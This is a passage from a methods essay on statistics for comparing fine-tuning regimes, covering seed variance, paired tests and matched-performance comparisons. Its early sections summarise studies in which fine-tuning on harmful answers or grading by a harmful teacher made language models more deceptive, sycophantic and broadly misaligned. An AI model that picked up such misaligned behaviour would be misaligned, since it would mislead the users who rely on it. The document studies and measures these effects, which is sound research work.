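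But the data are limited, because the misalignment rate was only about 2% and most of the misaligned answers came from two questions. An 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 2% from one of 1% would take roughly 2,300 answers at each rank, before accounting for differences between seeds. Cundy also notes that models with lower loss more often answered in code, which the judge tended to rate as incoherent, so the coherence filter removed more of their answers. That alone could produce some of the decline at high ranks. Above rank 192, the base model was also compressed to 4 bits to save memory, so the largest adapters differed from the rest in more than rank.

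### The disagreement about model size

Schreiber and Goldstein report that larger models become more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models (p = 0.012). Jason tested 12 models with up to 235 billion parameters and found no effect of size above 1 billion. Domingues and colleagues also found no clear relationship in eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

The larger models may have learned more about insecure code during training, which could explain some of this. Schreiber and Goldstein gave every open model one pass through the same data, with a learning rate set for each model by a rule of thumb. Expressing progress as a share of each model's own final score hides any difference in how much the models learned. Their correlation also depends on a few models above 200 billion parameters, as they acknowledge. The studies also used different questions and training data.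 Plotting misalignment against held-out loss for small and large models on the same graph would show whether size matters beyond how much each model learned.

### Dividing by misalignment in the trained domain

When checkpoints at equal scores aren't available, a researcher can divide the misalignment a model shows elsewhere by the misalignment it shows in the domain it was trained on:

spread = misalignment in other domains / misalignment in the trained domain

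Askin and colleagues used this ratio in experiments with an artificial language and a small model trained from scratch. Each task has two coherent answers, such as the last step of a sequence or the first, and they simply call one aligned and the other misaligned. After teaching the model all the aligned answers, they fine-tuned it on misaligned answers in one domain and measured how much more often it gave misaligned answers in other domains.

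Misalignment spread further on tasks the aligned model had learned well, perhaps because those tasks were easier to misalign in the trained domain. Dividing the spread by the amount of misalignment in that domain weakened the pattern but did not remove it, though there were only six tasks.

Another experiment varied how much of the pretraining data contained misaligned answers. As that share rose from 32.5% to 100%, misalignment in other domains on the hardest task rose from about 7% to 15%, and its ratio to misalignment in the trained domain rose from 20% to 37%. By these figures, misalignment in the trained domain rose from about 35% to 41%. If the ratio had stayed at 20%, that rise would have brought misalignment in other domains to only about 8%, so stronger learning in the trained domain accounts for little of the increase.

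The ratio of misalignment elsewhere to misalignment in the trained domain corrects for how much a run has learned only if the two rise in proportion. Suppose a regime produces 40% misaligned answers in the trained domain and 4% elsewhere after 100 steps, then 80% and 20% after 200. Its ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.25, so a 100-step run and a 200-step run would seem to spread misalignment differently, even though they lie on the same trade-off curve. Comparing the two runs at 40% misalignment in the trained domain gives 4% elsewhere for both. The ratio also becomes unstable when misalignment in the trained domain is close to zero, and it keeps rising with further training after misalignment in the trained domain has reached its ceiling.

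Askin and colleagues also compared SFT with on-policy training when the source of harm is a misaligned teacher model. On harmless prompts, a Llama 8B student either copied the teacher's filtered answers (SFT) or wrote its own answers and had the teacher score each token (on-policy distillation). The student's misalignment rate rose from 6.7% to 57.6% with SFT and to 67.2% with on-policy distillation. Both methods used the same number of training steps, with learning rates tuned separately, but the student may have learned more from the teacher under one method than the other. The result still shows that training a model on its own answers doesn't protect it when the feedback comes from a harmful source.

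### Control datasets with the same prompts

Some side effects come from fine-tuning in general, not from harmful answers. A control dataset separates these effects from those caused by harmful answers by keeping the harmful dataset's prompts and format but replacing its answers with good ones. Domingues and colleagues built controls for 12 of their 13 harmful datasets and trained a model on each control with the same settings and seed they used for its harmful counterpart.

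They measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. For a behaviour that appears at rate r in the original model and r′ in the fine-tuned one, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

The normalisation makes changes look larger when a behaviour was already common, as deception was in these models. A rise from 60% to 77% gives 0.17 / 0.40 = 0.43, while the same 17-point rise from 5% gives 0.18.

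In groups of harmful and control runs with comparable changes in general capability, the average shifts were:

| Behaviour | Harmful answers | Control answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Neither the prompts nor a general loss of ability can therefore account for most of the change. However, the controls probably do not equalise how much training changes the model. A good answer tends to be close to what the original model would have written, so its loss starts lower and training on it changes the model less. This difference could explain some of the gap between the columns, and reporting each run's KL divergence from the original model would show how large it was.

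Subtracting the effect of a control run can change a conclusion. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60). Once they subtracted the loss from training on secure code, the correlation shrank to −0.15 and was no longer significant. Well-aligned models seem to be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. Developers still need to measure the total change, because that is what users experience.

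A control also can't show whether a model learned the harmful task. Domingues and colleagues rank eight models by their average shift over all 13 datasets, after one run per dataset at a single learning rate. For two of the datasets, they also checked how far each model had picked up the trained behaviour itself, on subjects absent from the training data:

| Model | Learned hallucination | Learned sycophancy | Average shift, all datasets |
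|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.995 | 0.675 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.974 | 0.224 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.831 | 0.455 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.479 | 0.832 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.672 | 0.263 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.930 | 0.535 | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.010 | 0.053 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

The two models that seem most resistant to emergent misalignment barely learned the trained behaviours. They may be resistant to misalignment, or these training settings may have had little effect on them. Domingues and colleagues suggest the second explanation for Qwen3.8-27B, because LoRA left part of its unusual architecture untouched. Training both models harder until they learn the harmful behaviour would distinguish these explanations. The ranking is more informative for Qwen3-32B, which learned both behaviours better than Gemma-3-4B but still had a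 slightly smaller average shift. However, the check is coarse because it uses only 23 questions for hallucination and 71 for sycophancy.

### Choosing checkpoints by coherence

Studies also differ in which checkpoint they report. In their RL experiments, Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong advice or insecure code. Later checkpoints were more misaligned but less coherent, so the researchers reported the last one below a limit on incoherence. The main text sets this limit at 5% incoherent answers *and* 15% by a looser definition, but the appendix uses *or* instead of *and*. A checkpoint with rates of 4% and 20% would pass under only one of these wordings.

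The rule can make a large difference, as in this invented run:

| Step | Task score | Incoherent answers | Misaligned share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 1% | 0% |
| 200 | 85% | 3% | 4% |
| 300 | 92% | 4% | 12% |
| 400 | 93% | 11% | 25% |

Choosing a checkpoint by a 5% limit on incoherence gives step 300, where misalignment is 12%. Misalignment is 25% if we keep the final model and 4% if we match at a task score of 85%. The last checkpoint with no misalignment is step 100.

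The coherence limit is useful for finding out how misaligned a model can become while remaining usable, but it is a poor basis for comparing regimes. A regime that keeps the model coherent for longer also gets more training before its misalignment is measured. Wang and colleagues used a different rule for their control runs, which rewarded *correct* answers, and chose a checkpoint shortly after the reward levelled off. The control runs never became misaligned, so this probably did not affect the contrast with the harmful runs, but using different rules for two harmful runs could affect the comparison between them.

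### What defences cost in task learning

A defence applied during training can reduce misalignment simply by making the model learn less. Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested such defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. According to Domingues and colleagues, regularisation during training (a penalty on certain changes to the model) reduces emergent misalignment but does not eliminate it. Readers can interpret a partial reduction like this only if they know how much of the task the defended model learned.

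Some other methods come with an estimate of how much they reduce task performance. Early stopping reduced the insecure-code skill by 7% on average in the seven cases of Schreiber and Goldstein, and the lower learning rate for GPT-4o reduced it by 2.3%. Jason's penalty on concentrated updates left training loss almost unchanged. Schreiber and Goldstein also describe a method called CAFT, which blocks selected internal features during training. It cut misalignment about tenfold in two models with a better trade-off than early stopping, but someone has to identify the features separately for each model.

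Most of these drops in learning were measured on a harmful task, and an ordinary developer doesn't need a model to be good at writing insecure code. A company that fine-tunes models for customers would apply a defence to all their data, most of it harmless, so the drop that matters to it is the one on harmless tasks. To measure the defence's benefit, it could compare the defended model with an undefended checkpoint that has the same score on a harmful task. If the two are equally misaligned, stopping training early would have worked as well as the defence.

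## What two, three or five seeds can show

Two runs of the same regime can have different side effects. Among Pandey's five runs of full fine-tuning, the run with the most forgetting lost about twice as many points as the run with the least. Before attributing a difference to the regime, a researcher has to know how large a difference chance alone could produce.

### The run is the unit of replication

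A claim about a training regime covers the runs it would produce with other seeds, so the relevant sample size is the number of runs. All the answers from one run come from the same weights. If the order of examples happened to make that model unusually harmful, asking it more questions only measures its harmfulness more precisely. Testing more checkpoints from the same run doesn't help either, because they share the same data order and starting weights.

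Suppose a researcher trains k runs and collects n answers from each. The variance of the regime's average is

σ_B² / k + σ_W² / (kn)

where σ_B² is the variance between runs and σ_W² is the variance of a single answer within a run. Only the second term shrinks as n grows. For example, let the average rate of misaligned answers be 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. A single yes-or-no answer at that rate has a standard deviation of about 30 points, which gives:

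| Runs | Answers per run | Total answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.9 |

A million answers from two runs give a less precise average than 500 answers from five, because the million answers still sample only two runs. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.03 points, about 70 times too small.

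The formula leaves out the random error that comes from which questions are on the test. If every run gets the same questions, averaging over more runs doesn't reduce this error, but much of it cancels when both regimes are compared on the same test.

Test questions are the right unit of analysis when the claim concerns one particular model, such as one a company has released. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Their methods for comparing training procedures do not apply to finished models that the researcher can't retrain, because only the test data can vary.

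*DAGent* (2026), which proposes a planning method for AI research agents, trained Qwen3-8B with two RL algorithms, using three seeds for each. It describes the gains as robust because no seed reversed the algorithms' order on any of three benchmarks. These nine comparisons come from only three pairs of runs. If the algorithms were equally good, the same one would still come out ahead in all three pairs on a given benchmark a quarter of the time. Agreement on the other two benchmarks adds some evidence, but less than new runs would.

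### How much runs differ

Runs tend to vary more outside the trained task, which is where side effects occur. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. On held-out examples of the task, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences that swap subject and object (a doctor visiting a lawyer does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor), they scored from 0% to 66.2%. If a researcher had used two of these runs to represent two different training regimes, their task scores would have been within 1.2 points of each other, but their scores on the swapped sentences could have differed by 66 points.

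Some of the variation in scores comes from the test rather than the models. To separate the two, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, calculates how much scores would vary if a run's errors on different questions were independent, and subtracts that from the observed variance. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, one of the tasks in Pandey's study. For the smaller model, the standard deviation was 0.80 points for test error but only 0.21 for the true error rate. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. A longer test would therefore remove most of the smaller model's variation but hardly any of the larger one's.

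The same method gave a true standard deviation for 1,000 image classifiers of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches, which the classifiers had not trained on. So if task scores vary little between runs, that is only weak evidence that side effects also vary little.

A seed also varies only what it controls. Bouthillier and colleagues retrained models on five tasks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Changing the starting weights generally produced less than half the variance that came from resampling the data. Running a new hyperparameter search produced about as much as changing the starting weights. When all of a researcher's runs share the same data and tuned settings, their results are correlated, and the variance of their average becomes

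V/k + ((k − 1)/k) ρV

where V is the variance of a single result and ρ is the correlation. As k grows, this approaches ρV instead of zero. With ρ = 0.5, even a thousand seeds are worth no more than two fully independent repetitions. Bouthillier and colleagues found about that value for BERT on RTE when they varied only the starting weights, and the other four tasks did worse. Seeds alone can support a claim about a regime with its particular dataset and learning rate. A claim that LoRA in general forgets less also needs new data and new tuning.

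### What the arithmetic allows

The table gives some limits for a comparison with the same number of runs for each regime:

| Runs per regime | 95% interval for the standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Multiplier for a paired t interval | Smallest p, sign-flip test | Smallest p, permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 12.71 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 4.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
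| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 2.78 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.62 to 2.5 | 2.57 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 12 | 0.71 to 1.7 | 2.20 | 0.0005 | below 0.000001 |

The second column assumes that results follow a normal distribution. With three runs, an estimated standard deviation of 1 point is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 6 points. The standard deviations below 1.6 points that *DAGent* reports could therefore come from a method whose true standard deviation is 10 points.

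To get a paired t interval, a researcher takes the difference between the regimes for each seed, averages the differences, and adds and subtracts a multiplier times s/√k, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and k is the number of seeds. With many seeds, the multiplier is about 1.96. With three it is 4.30, so the interval extends almost 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average. With two, it extends about 9 standard deviations either side.

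The two tests in the last columns don't assume a normal distribution. The sign-flip test assumes that if the regimes are equivalent, each paired difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Three differences have 2³ = 8 possible sign patterns. The most extreme results are all positive and all negative, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/8 = 0.25, however large the differences are. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

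The permutation test doesn't use the pairing. It measures how often a random division of the runs into two groups would separate them as well. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and two of them are the most extreme, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With five runs per regime, there are 252 ways. In Pandey's runs, the lowest forgetting under full fine-tuning (12.1 points) was far above the highest under LoRA (2.1), so a permutation test that treats the ten runs as independent gives p = 2/252, or 0.008, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. The test doesn't correct for how little the LoRA runs had learned.

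### What a small p-value from three pairs assumes

A paired t-test can give a p-value far below 0.25 with three pairs. Suppose forgetting is 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 points higher under regime A than under regime B with three seeds. The mean difference is 2.0 with a standard error of 0.115, so t = 17.3 and p = 0.003. The sign-flip test gives p = 0.25 for the same data. The p-values differ only because the t-test assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, which makes a fourth difference far from these three very unlikely.

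If the third difference were 5.2 instead of 2.2, A would look worse, with an average difference of 3.0, but p would rise to 0.11 because the larger spread raises the estimated standard deviation. With so few pairs, the p-value depends mostly on whether the results happen to lie close together. Zhang and colleagues obtained p-values of 0.08 from three seeds, which is lower than either of the other tests could give, so their p-values also depend on an assumption about the distribution.

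It is often reasonable to assume that scores averaged over many questions are normally distributed, and Bouthillier and colleagues found that a normal distribution fit the scores in their experiments well. The assumption fails when some runs go wrong in a way the others don't. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* reports results from fine-tuning a large BERT model with 625 combinations of seeds on each of three small datasets and 225 on a larger one. On two of the small datasets, MRPC and RTE, the scores had two peaks, one for successful runs and one for runs that had diverged and did little better than always giving the more common answer.

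Runs can also split into groups without any run obviously failing. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that Juneja and colleagues found McCoy's 100 models in separate low-loss regions of weight space. Models in one region used grammar to solve the difficult sentences, while those in the other relied on which words the sentences shared.

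A few seeds can easily miss one of the groups. If a fifth of a regime's runs collapse, three runs will contain no collapse 51% of the time. Those three will probably agree closely, so a t-test will understate the uncertainty. If none of three runs collapses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the collapse rate is 63%. The limit is 45% for five runs and 22% for twelve. This matters most for safety side effects, where a developer may care more about the occasional bad run than about the average.

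### Twelve seeds in DataFlex-RL

An RL experiment in *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows unusually clearly what extra seeds change. It tested rules for choosing which of a model's answers to learn from, how much weight to give each, or which subjects the next questions come from. Researchers have proposed many such rules, but the published gains often come with other changes to the training recipe, so Liang and colleagues kept the recipe fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under 13 configurations, using the same 12 seeds for each, and tested every model on 12 benchmarks in mathematics, logic and science.

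Ordinary GRPO, which uses all the answers equally, raised the average score from 42.01% to 49.77%. None of the eight rules for selecting or weighting answers clearly improved on that. The last two columns below are not in the paper, but follow from its published intervals:

| Rule | Difference from ordinary GRPO (points) | 95% interval | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation with ordinary GRPO |
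|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep questions of medium difficulty | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Keep answers with the most varied rewards | −0.58 | −1.39 to 0.23 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Keep answers with the most reward per token | −0.90 | −1.87 to 0.08 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Keep answers with the largest advantages | −0.38 | −1.14 to 0.38 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Give unlikely tokens less weight | −0.28 | −1.15 to 0.60 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
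| Weight by square root of advantage | −0.86 | −3.28 to 1.57 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Weight by exponential of advantage | −0.23 | −1.44 to 0.98 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Give middling rewards double weight | −0.02 | −0.61 to 0.57 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Keeping the answers with the largest advantages was the best of the four selection rules over the first three seeds, but it did worse than ordinary GRPO over all 12. A researcher who stopped at three seeds, as many do, could have recommended it.

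The square-root rule's standard deviation is about five times the 0.8 of ordinary GRPO. A single run that finished about 14 points below the others would be enough to produce a spread that large. If so, a researcher with three seeds would have had a 75% chance of missing that run and concluding that the method was as steady as the other methods.

Three further rules changed the mix of subjects during training. They beat their own control, a fixed equal mix, by 0.16, 0.45 and 0.61 points. The largest gain looks like the best candidate for a real improvement, because its interval (−0.02 to 1.25) only just includes zero. However, that control scored 49.00%, while the ordinary GRPO runs, which also mixed the subjects equally, scored 49.77%. This 0.77-point gap is larger than any of the three gains, so all three rules would have shown a small loss against the ordinary GRPO runs. Treating the 24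 control runs as independent gives p ≈ 0.02 for the gap, so something besides the seeds may have differed between the two sets of runs.

Liang and colleagues conclude that none of the rules gives a reproducible improvement at this precision, but do not claim that the rules are equivalent to ordinary GRPO. With 12 pairs and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 1.1 points. It could easily have missed a gain of half a point.

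The precision also depends on the model. Ordinary GRPO runs on Llama-3.1-8B had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the same precision would take about five times as many seeds for that model. In some smaller experiments, which covered 14 settings with three seeds each, the reported standard deviations ranged from 0.11 to 4.09 points. Even if all 14 settings had the same true standard deviation, the largest estimate would typically be about eight times the smallest, though some settings may really be steadier than others.

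More seeds would not have settled which benchmarks to average. Liang and colleagues ranked nine configurations of another Qwen model by a summary score that left out logic tests, and this ranking had a correlation of −0.33 with the ranking on all 12 benchmarks. They attribute the disagreement to the missing logic tests. Seed noise may also have contributed a good deal, since each configuration had three seeds and the best and worst were only 0.9 points apart on the shorter summary.

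### When pairing by seed helps

Pairing compares A and B within each seed, on the theory that some of the luck affects both regimes equally and cancels. The variance of the difference is

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ is now the correlation between the two regimes' results across seeds. If both standard deviations are 1 point, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.41 points at ρ = 0, 1 point at ρ = 0.5 and 0.63 at ρ = 0.8.

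Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing whenever in doubt, since it should do no harm even where it doesn't help. This is sound advice with many runs, but with three per regime, pairing can widen the interval. A 95% interval from three pairs multiplies the standard error by 4.30. An unpaired comparison of the same six runs multiplies it by only 2.78, because it estimates a common standard deviation from both groups. On average, pairing gives the narrower interval only if the correlation between paired runs is at least a little over 0.5. With five runs per regime, the threshold is about 0.3.

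Whether two regimes reach such a correlation depends on what the seed controls. If both use the same dataset, batch size and kind of adapter, the same seed can give them the same examples in the same order and the same starting weights. If one uses LoRA and the other full fine-tuning, they have no adapter weights to share. Creating the adapter may also use random numbers before the program shuffles the data, so "seed 1" produces a different order in each regime. Separate random number generators for data order and initialisation avoid this. In a comparison of SFT with RL, the seed may fix the order of the questions, but the RL model still trains on answers it generates itself.

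Sharing a source of randomness also achieves little if that source has little effect by itself. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* found that data order and initialisation contributed about equally to the variation between runs. But judging by the paper's averages, fixing either one while varying the other removed at most about a quarter of the variance on any of the four tasks. Most of the variance came from the particular combination of the two. Jordan's experiments with image classifiers also confirmed an earlier finding that very slight changes to the starting weights can be enough to produce the full variation between runs, though this depended on the length of training. So if two regimes share a seed but take different first training steps, the random variation in their results may soon be mostly unrelated.

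Matching the seeds seems to have cancelled almost none of the noise in *DataFlex-RL*, where the correlations in the table range from −0.6 to 0.5 and average 0.07. Pairing did little harm, because with 12 runs the paired multiplier is only slightly larger than the unpaired one. A researcher who has three seeds and no reason to expect a high correlation may do better with an unpaired analysis, but has to choose it before seeing the results.

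### Why bootstrapping three runs fails

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing runs at random from the ones available, with replacement, and averaging each draw. The middle 95% of these averages forms the interval. With three runs there are only 27 equally likely draws, and one of them picks the lowest run three times. Its probability is 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the interval's lower end is the lowest run. By the same reasoning, its upper end is the highest run.

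An interval from the lowest to the highest of three results misses the true median whenever all three fall on the same side of it. This happens a quarter of the time, so the "95%" interval covers the median only 75% of the time. Applied to three paired differences, the interval excludes zero whenever all three have the same sign, so it would indicate a difference between identical regimes in a quarter of comparisons. Resampling more times doesn't help, because every draw comes from the same three runs.

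*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports the same weakness in a more favourable setting. The study bootstrapped the average score of RL programs trained separately on each of 26 Atari games. The confidence intervals were still too narrow with three runs per game, but were good with ten. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five. When Agarwal and colleagues ran five of the published algorithms 100 times each, the results suggested that two of them ranked in the opposite order from the one reported in their papers.

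They also reject fixing the seeds as a solution. Fixing them makes a result repeatable but doesn't show whether it would hold for other seeds, and a particular set of seeds may favour one algorithm.

### Borrowing strength from other models and tasks

Training an algorithm three times on each of 26 games takes 78 separate runs, which together give a much better estimate of its average performance than three runs on one game. Testing three trained models on 26 benchmarks doesn't have the same benefit, because all the results come from the same three training runs.

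Researchers who fine-tune several models on several tasks can pool their results in a similar way. Suppose they compare two regimes on six models, with three pairs of runs per model. If the paired differences vary equally on every model, they can use all six sets to estimate one standard deviation, and the multiplier for each model's interval falls from 4.30 to 2.18. The assumption needs checking, since the Llama runs in *DataFlex-RL* varied twice as much as the Qwen runs.

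Partial pooling goes further and adjusts the estimated effects themselves. It moves each model's estimate towards the average over all models, and it moves noisy estimates furthest. The weight on a model's own result is

w = τ² / (τ² + s²/k)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between models, s is the standard deviation of the paired differences within a model, and k is the number of pairs. With τ = 1, s = 3 and k = 3, the weight is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. If the regimes differ by 5 points on one model and by 2 on average, the adjusted estimate for that model is 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.75 points. An unusually large result from three seeds is more likely to be partly luck than a result near the average, and partial pooling corrects for that. The same approach suits Cundy's comparison of LoRA ranks, where neighbouring ranks probably behave alike.

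Pooling relies on the models being similar enough that results from one help estimate the effect in another, and it can hide a real exception. Six models also give only a rough estimate of τ. For a claim about untested models, the unit of replication is the model. In this example, even unlimited seeds would leave a standard error of τ/√6 = 0.41 points on the average effect, and only more models would reduce it.

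### How many pairs a comparison needs

The number of pairs depends on the size of the effect relative to the standard deviation of the paired differences. For an 80% chance that a two-sided t-test gives p < 0.05:

| True effect, in standard deviations of the paired difference | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3.3 | 3 |

Three seeds are enough to detect very large effects, such as the difference in forgetting on MMLU between the harsh and mild SFT settings that Joshi and colleagues compared, but they are rarely enough to rank two well-tuned methods. At the noise level in *DataFlex-RL*, detecting a half-point gain would take nearly 50 pairs of runs.

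Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that detecting an effect of about one standard deviation takes 29 runs per method, but their standard is stricter. They require a 95% chance of detection, and they use the standard deviation of single runs rather than of paired differences. They also define the effect differently, as one method beating the other in 75% of comparisons between single runs.

A pilot with three pairs gives a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the true value is twice the estimate, the comparison needs roughly four times as many pairs as the pilot suggests. Earlier experiments with the same model and task usually give a better estimate. Researchers should also fix the number of seeds in advance, because adding seeds until the result becomes significant raises the chance of a false positive.

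Training ten pairs of a large model takes a lot of compute, and few of the adapter papers that Li and colleagues reviewed clearly reported repeated runs of both methods and the resulting uncertainty. The variance formula implies that once measurement noise within a run is well below the variation between runs, more test questions add almost no precision, and a fixed compute budget is better used for another seed. Researchers can also run more seeds on a smaller model, though its results may not carry over to the larger one. If neither is possible, they can still list every run's task score and side effect, so that others can add their own runs to the comparison later.

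## Putting an interval on a matched difference

At 70% accuracy, regime B had forgotten 1.33 points more than regime A. That figure comes from one run of each regime, and an interval around it has to allow for error in both the forgetting and the accuracy used for matching.

### How an error in the score affects the reading

Suppose a checkpoint has measured task performance P and measured side effect F, and the trade-off curve has slope b near the matching level s. The side effect read at the level is

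R = F − b(P − s)

If the checkpoint scored 1 point above the level, this takes off the side effect that came with the extra point. Treating the slope as known, the variance of the reading is

Var(R) = Var(F) + b² Var(P) − 2b Cov(F, P)

With 500 test questions, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points. Just below 70%, A's forgetting rises by 0.2 points per point of accuracy, so a 2-point error in its accuracy changes the estimate of its forgetting by 0.4 points. Just above 70%, forgetting rises by 0.83 points per point of accuracy, so the same error changes the estimate by 1.7 points, more than the matched difference itself.

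The covariance can lower or raise the standard error of the reading. If A's forgetting has a standard error of 1 point and the slope is 0.83, the reading has a standard error of 2.0 points when the errors in score and forgetting are uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 1.5, and a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 2.4. The correlation is positive when some runs train a little faster, because they score higher and forget more. These runs have only moved further along their own curve, so reading at a fixed score cancels the movement. The correlation is negative when a lucky order of examples improves the score and also protects older abilities.

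Errors that both regimes share distort the comparison less. If the test questions were 2 points too easy for every checkpoint, a measured 70% would be a true 68% for both A and B, so they would still be matched, but at a slightly different level. The difference at a true 70% would be the difference at a measured 72%, which is 0.33 points.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they estimate the dose at which a given share of patients respond. Oron and Flournoy (2017), in *Centered Isotonic Regression*, get an interval for the dose by dividing the width of the interval for the response by the local slope. In simulations with five doses and 20 to 80 patients, their 90% intervals contained the true dose 92% to 95% of the time for smooth curves, but only 74% to 84% of the time for staircase-shaped curves. An interval computed this way for the training step at which a run reaches 70%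 is likely to miss the true step too often if the score rises in jumps separated by flat stretches.

### One reading per run

With several seeds, a researcher doesn't need to estimate each term of the variance. The recommended analysis is to build one trade-off curve per run, read each curve at the level, subtract within each pair of runs that share a seed, and treat those differences as the data. Here are invented readings at 70% for three seeds:

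| Seed | A: forgetting | B: forgetting | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 5.33 | 1.33 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so their mean has a standard error of 1.14/√3 = 0.66. The multiplier for three pairs is 4.30, so the 95% interval runs from −1.5 to 4.2 points, and p is about 0.18. A forgot less with every seed, but the data are compatible with B forgetting less on average. If the true mean and standard deviation were as estimated, about eight pairs would give an 80% chance of a significant result.

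Other fields use the same approach for repeated measurements. *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research* discusses lymph nodes measured in several slices of several samples from each of 12 subjects. Because slices from one subject resemble each other, the paper suggests calculating one summary per subject and running the t-test on the 12 summaries. *On summary measure analysis of linear trend repeated measures data* uses the slope of each subject's measurements over time as the summary. For training runs, the summary can be the side effect at one performance level or its average over a range of levels. The gap between A and B averages 0.9 points between 60% and 72% accuracy, and this average depends less on any single checkpoint than the gap at 70% does.

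The scatter among the differences reflects errors in the score and the side effect, but not errors that every run shares, such as those from an unrepresentative set of questions. Shared errors can be large. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares a network with memory and one without on tasks set in small grid-like maps. Estimating the gap between them to within 5 points takes 21 seeds if the claim covers only the maps tested, but 178 seeds if it covers maps in general and 64 maps are tested.

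A difference reported as a percentage needs its own interval. In the table, A forgot 25% less than B, a ratio of 0.75. *Ratios* (2007) explains Fieller's method, which finds every ratio r for which the data are compatible with A − rB having a mean of zero. For these three seeds, the 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 1.49, so A might forget anywhere from 59% less to 49% more than B. If B's own forgetting is not clearly different from zero, the interval is unbounded, and the paper should report the difference in points instead.

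### Averaging, regression and resampling

Some researchers average the seeds first and compare the two average curves. If they average at equal accuracy, they get the same 1.33 points but lose the scatter across seeds that they need for an interval. *Information Limits of Replay-Free Recurrent State Migration* (2026) reports a case where that scatter matters. One interpolation method had a lower average error than another over five seeds, but a higher error on two of them, and a paired t-test gave p = 0.475. In another experiment in the paper, a single seed contributed 95.7% of the summed error.

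Averaging runs at the same step can also shift the curve. Suppose two runs follow A's trade-off curve exactly but at different speeds. At some step, one has 64% accuracy and 2.8 points of forgetting, and the other has 76% and 9. Their average is 70% accuracy and 5.9 points of forgetting, although each run has forgotten only 4 points when it passes 70%. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) avoided this by saving each run's checkpoints when a measure of training progress first reached 1, 3 and 5. The eight runs reached 3 at steps ranging from 84 to 98.

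Another option is a regression over all the checkpoints, with task performance as a covariate:

side effect = a + c × regime + b × performance + error

Here c is meant to be the difference between regimes at equal performance. Fitted to the ten original checkpoints of A and B, the regression gives an estimate that B forgets 1.05 points *less* than A at every accuracy. Without A's checkpoints at 76% and 78%, which are above B's highest accuracy, the estimate is that B forgets 0.64 points *more*. The regression assumes that both regimes follow straight lines with the same slope, but A's curve bends sharply. Noise in the scores also tends to flatten the fitted slope, for the same reason that checkpoints selected by score regress towards their regime's mean.

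Statisticians call this analysis of covariance. *A Comparison of Analysis of Covariate-Adjusted Residuals and Analysis of Covariance* (2009) considers it inappropriate when the covariate depends strongly on the treatment, as task performance does on the regime. Anyone who uses it anyway should at least cluster the standard errors by run, since checkpoints from one run are not independent. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) describes bootstrap methods for clustered data that are often much more reliable than the usual large-sample formulas. These methods correct the width of the interval, but they don't fix a line that fits the data badly.

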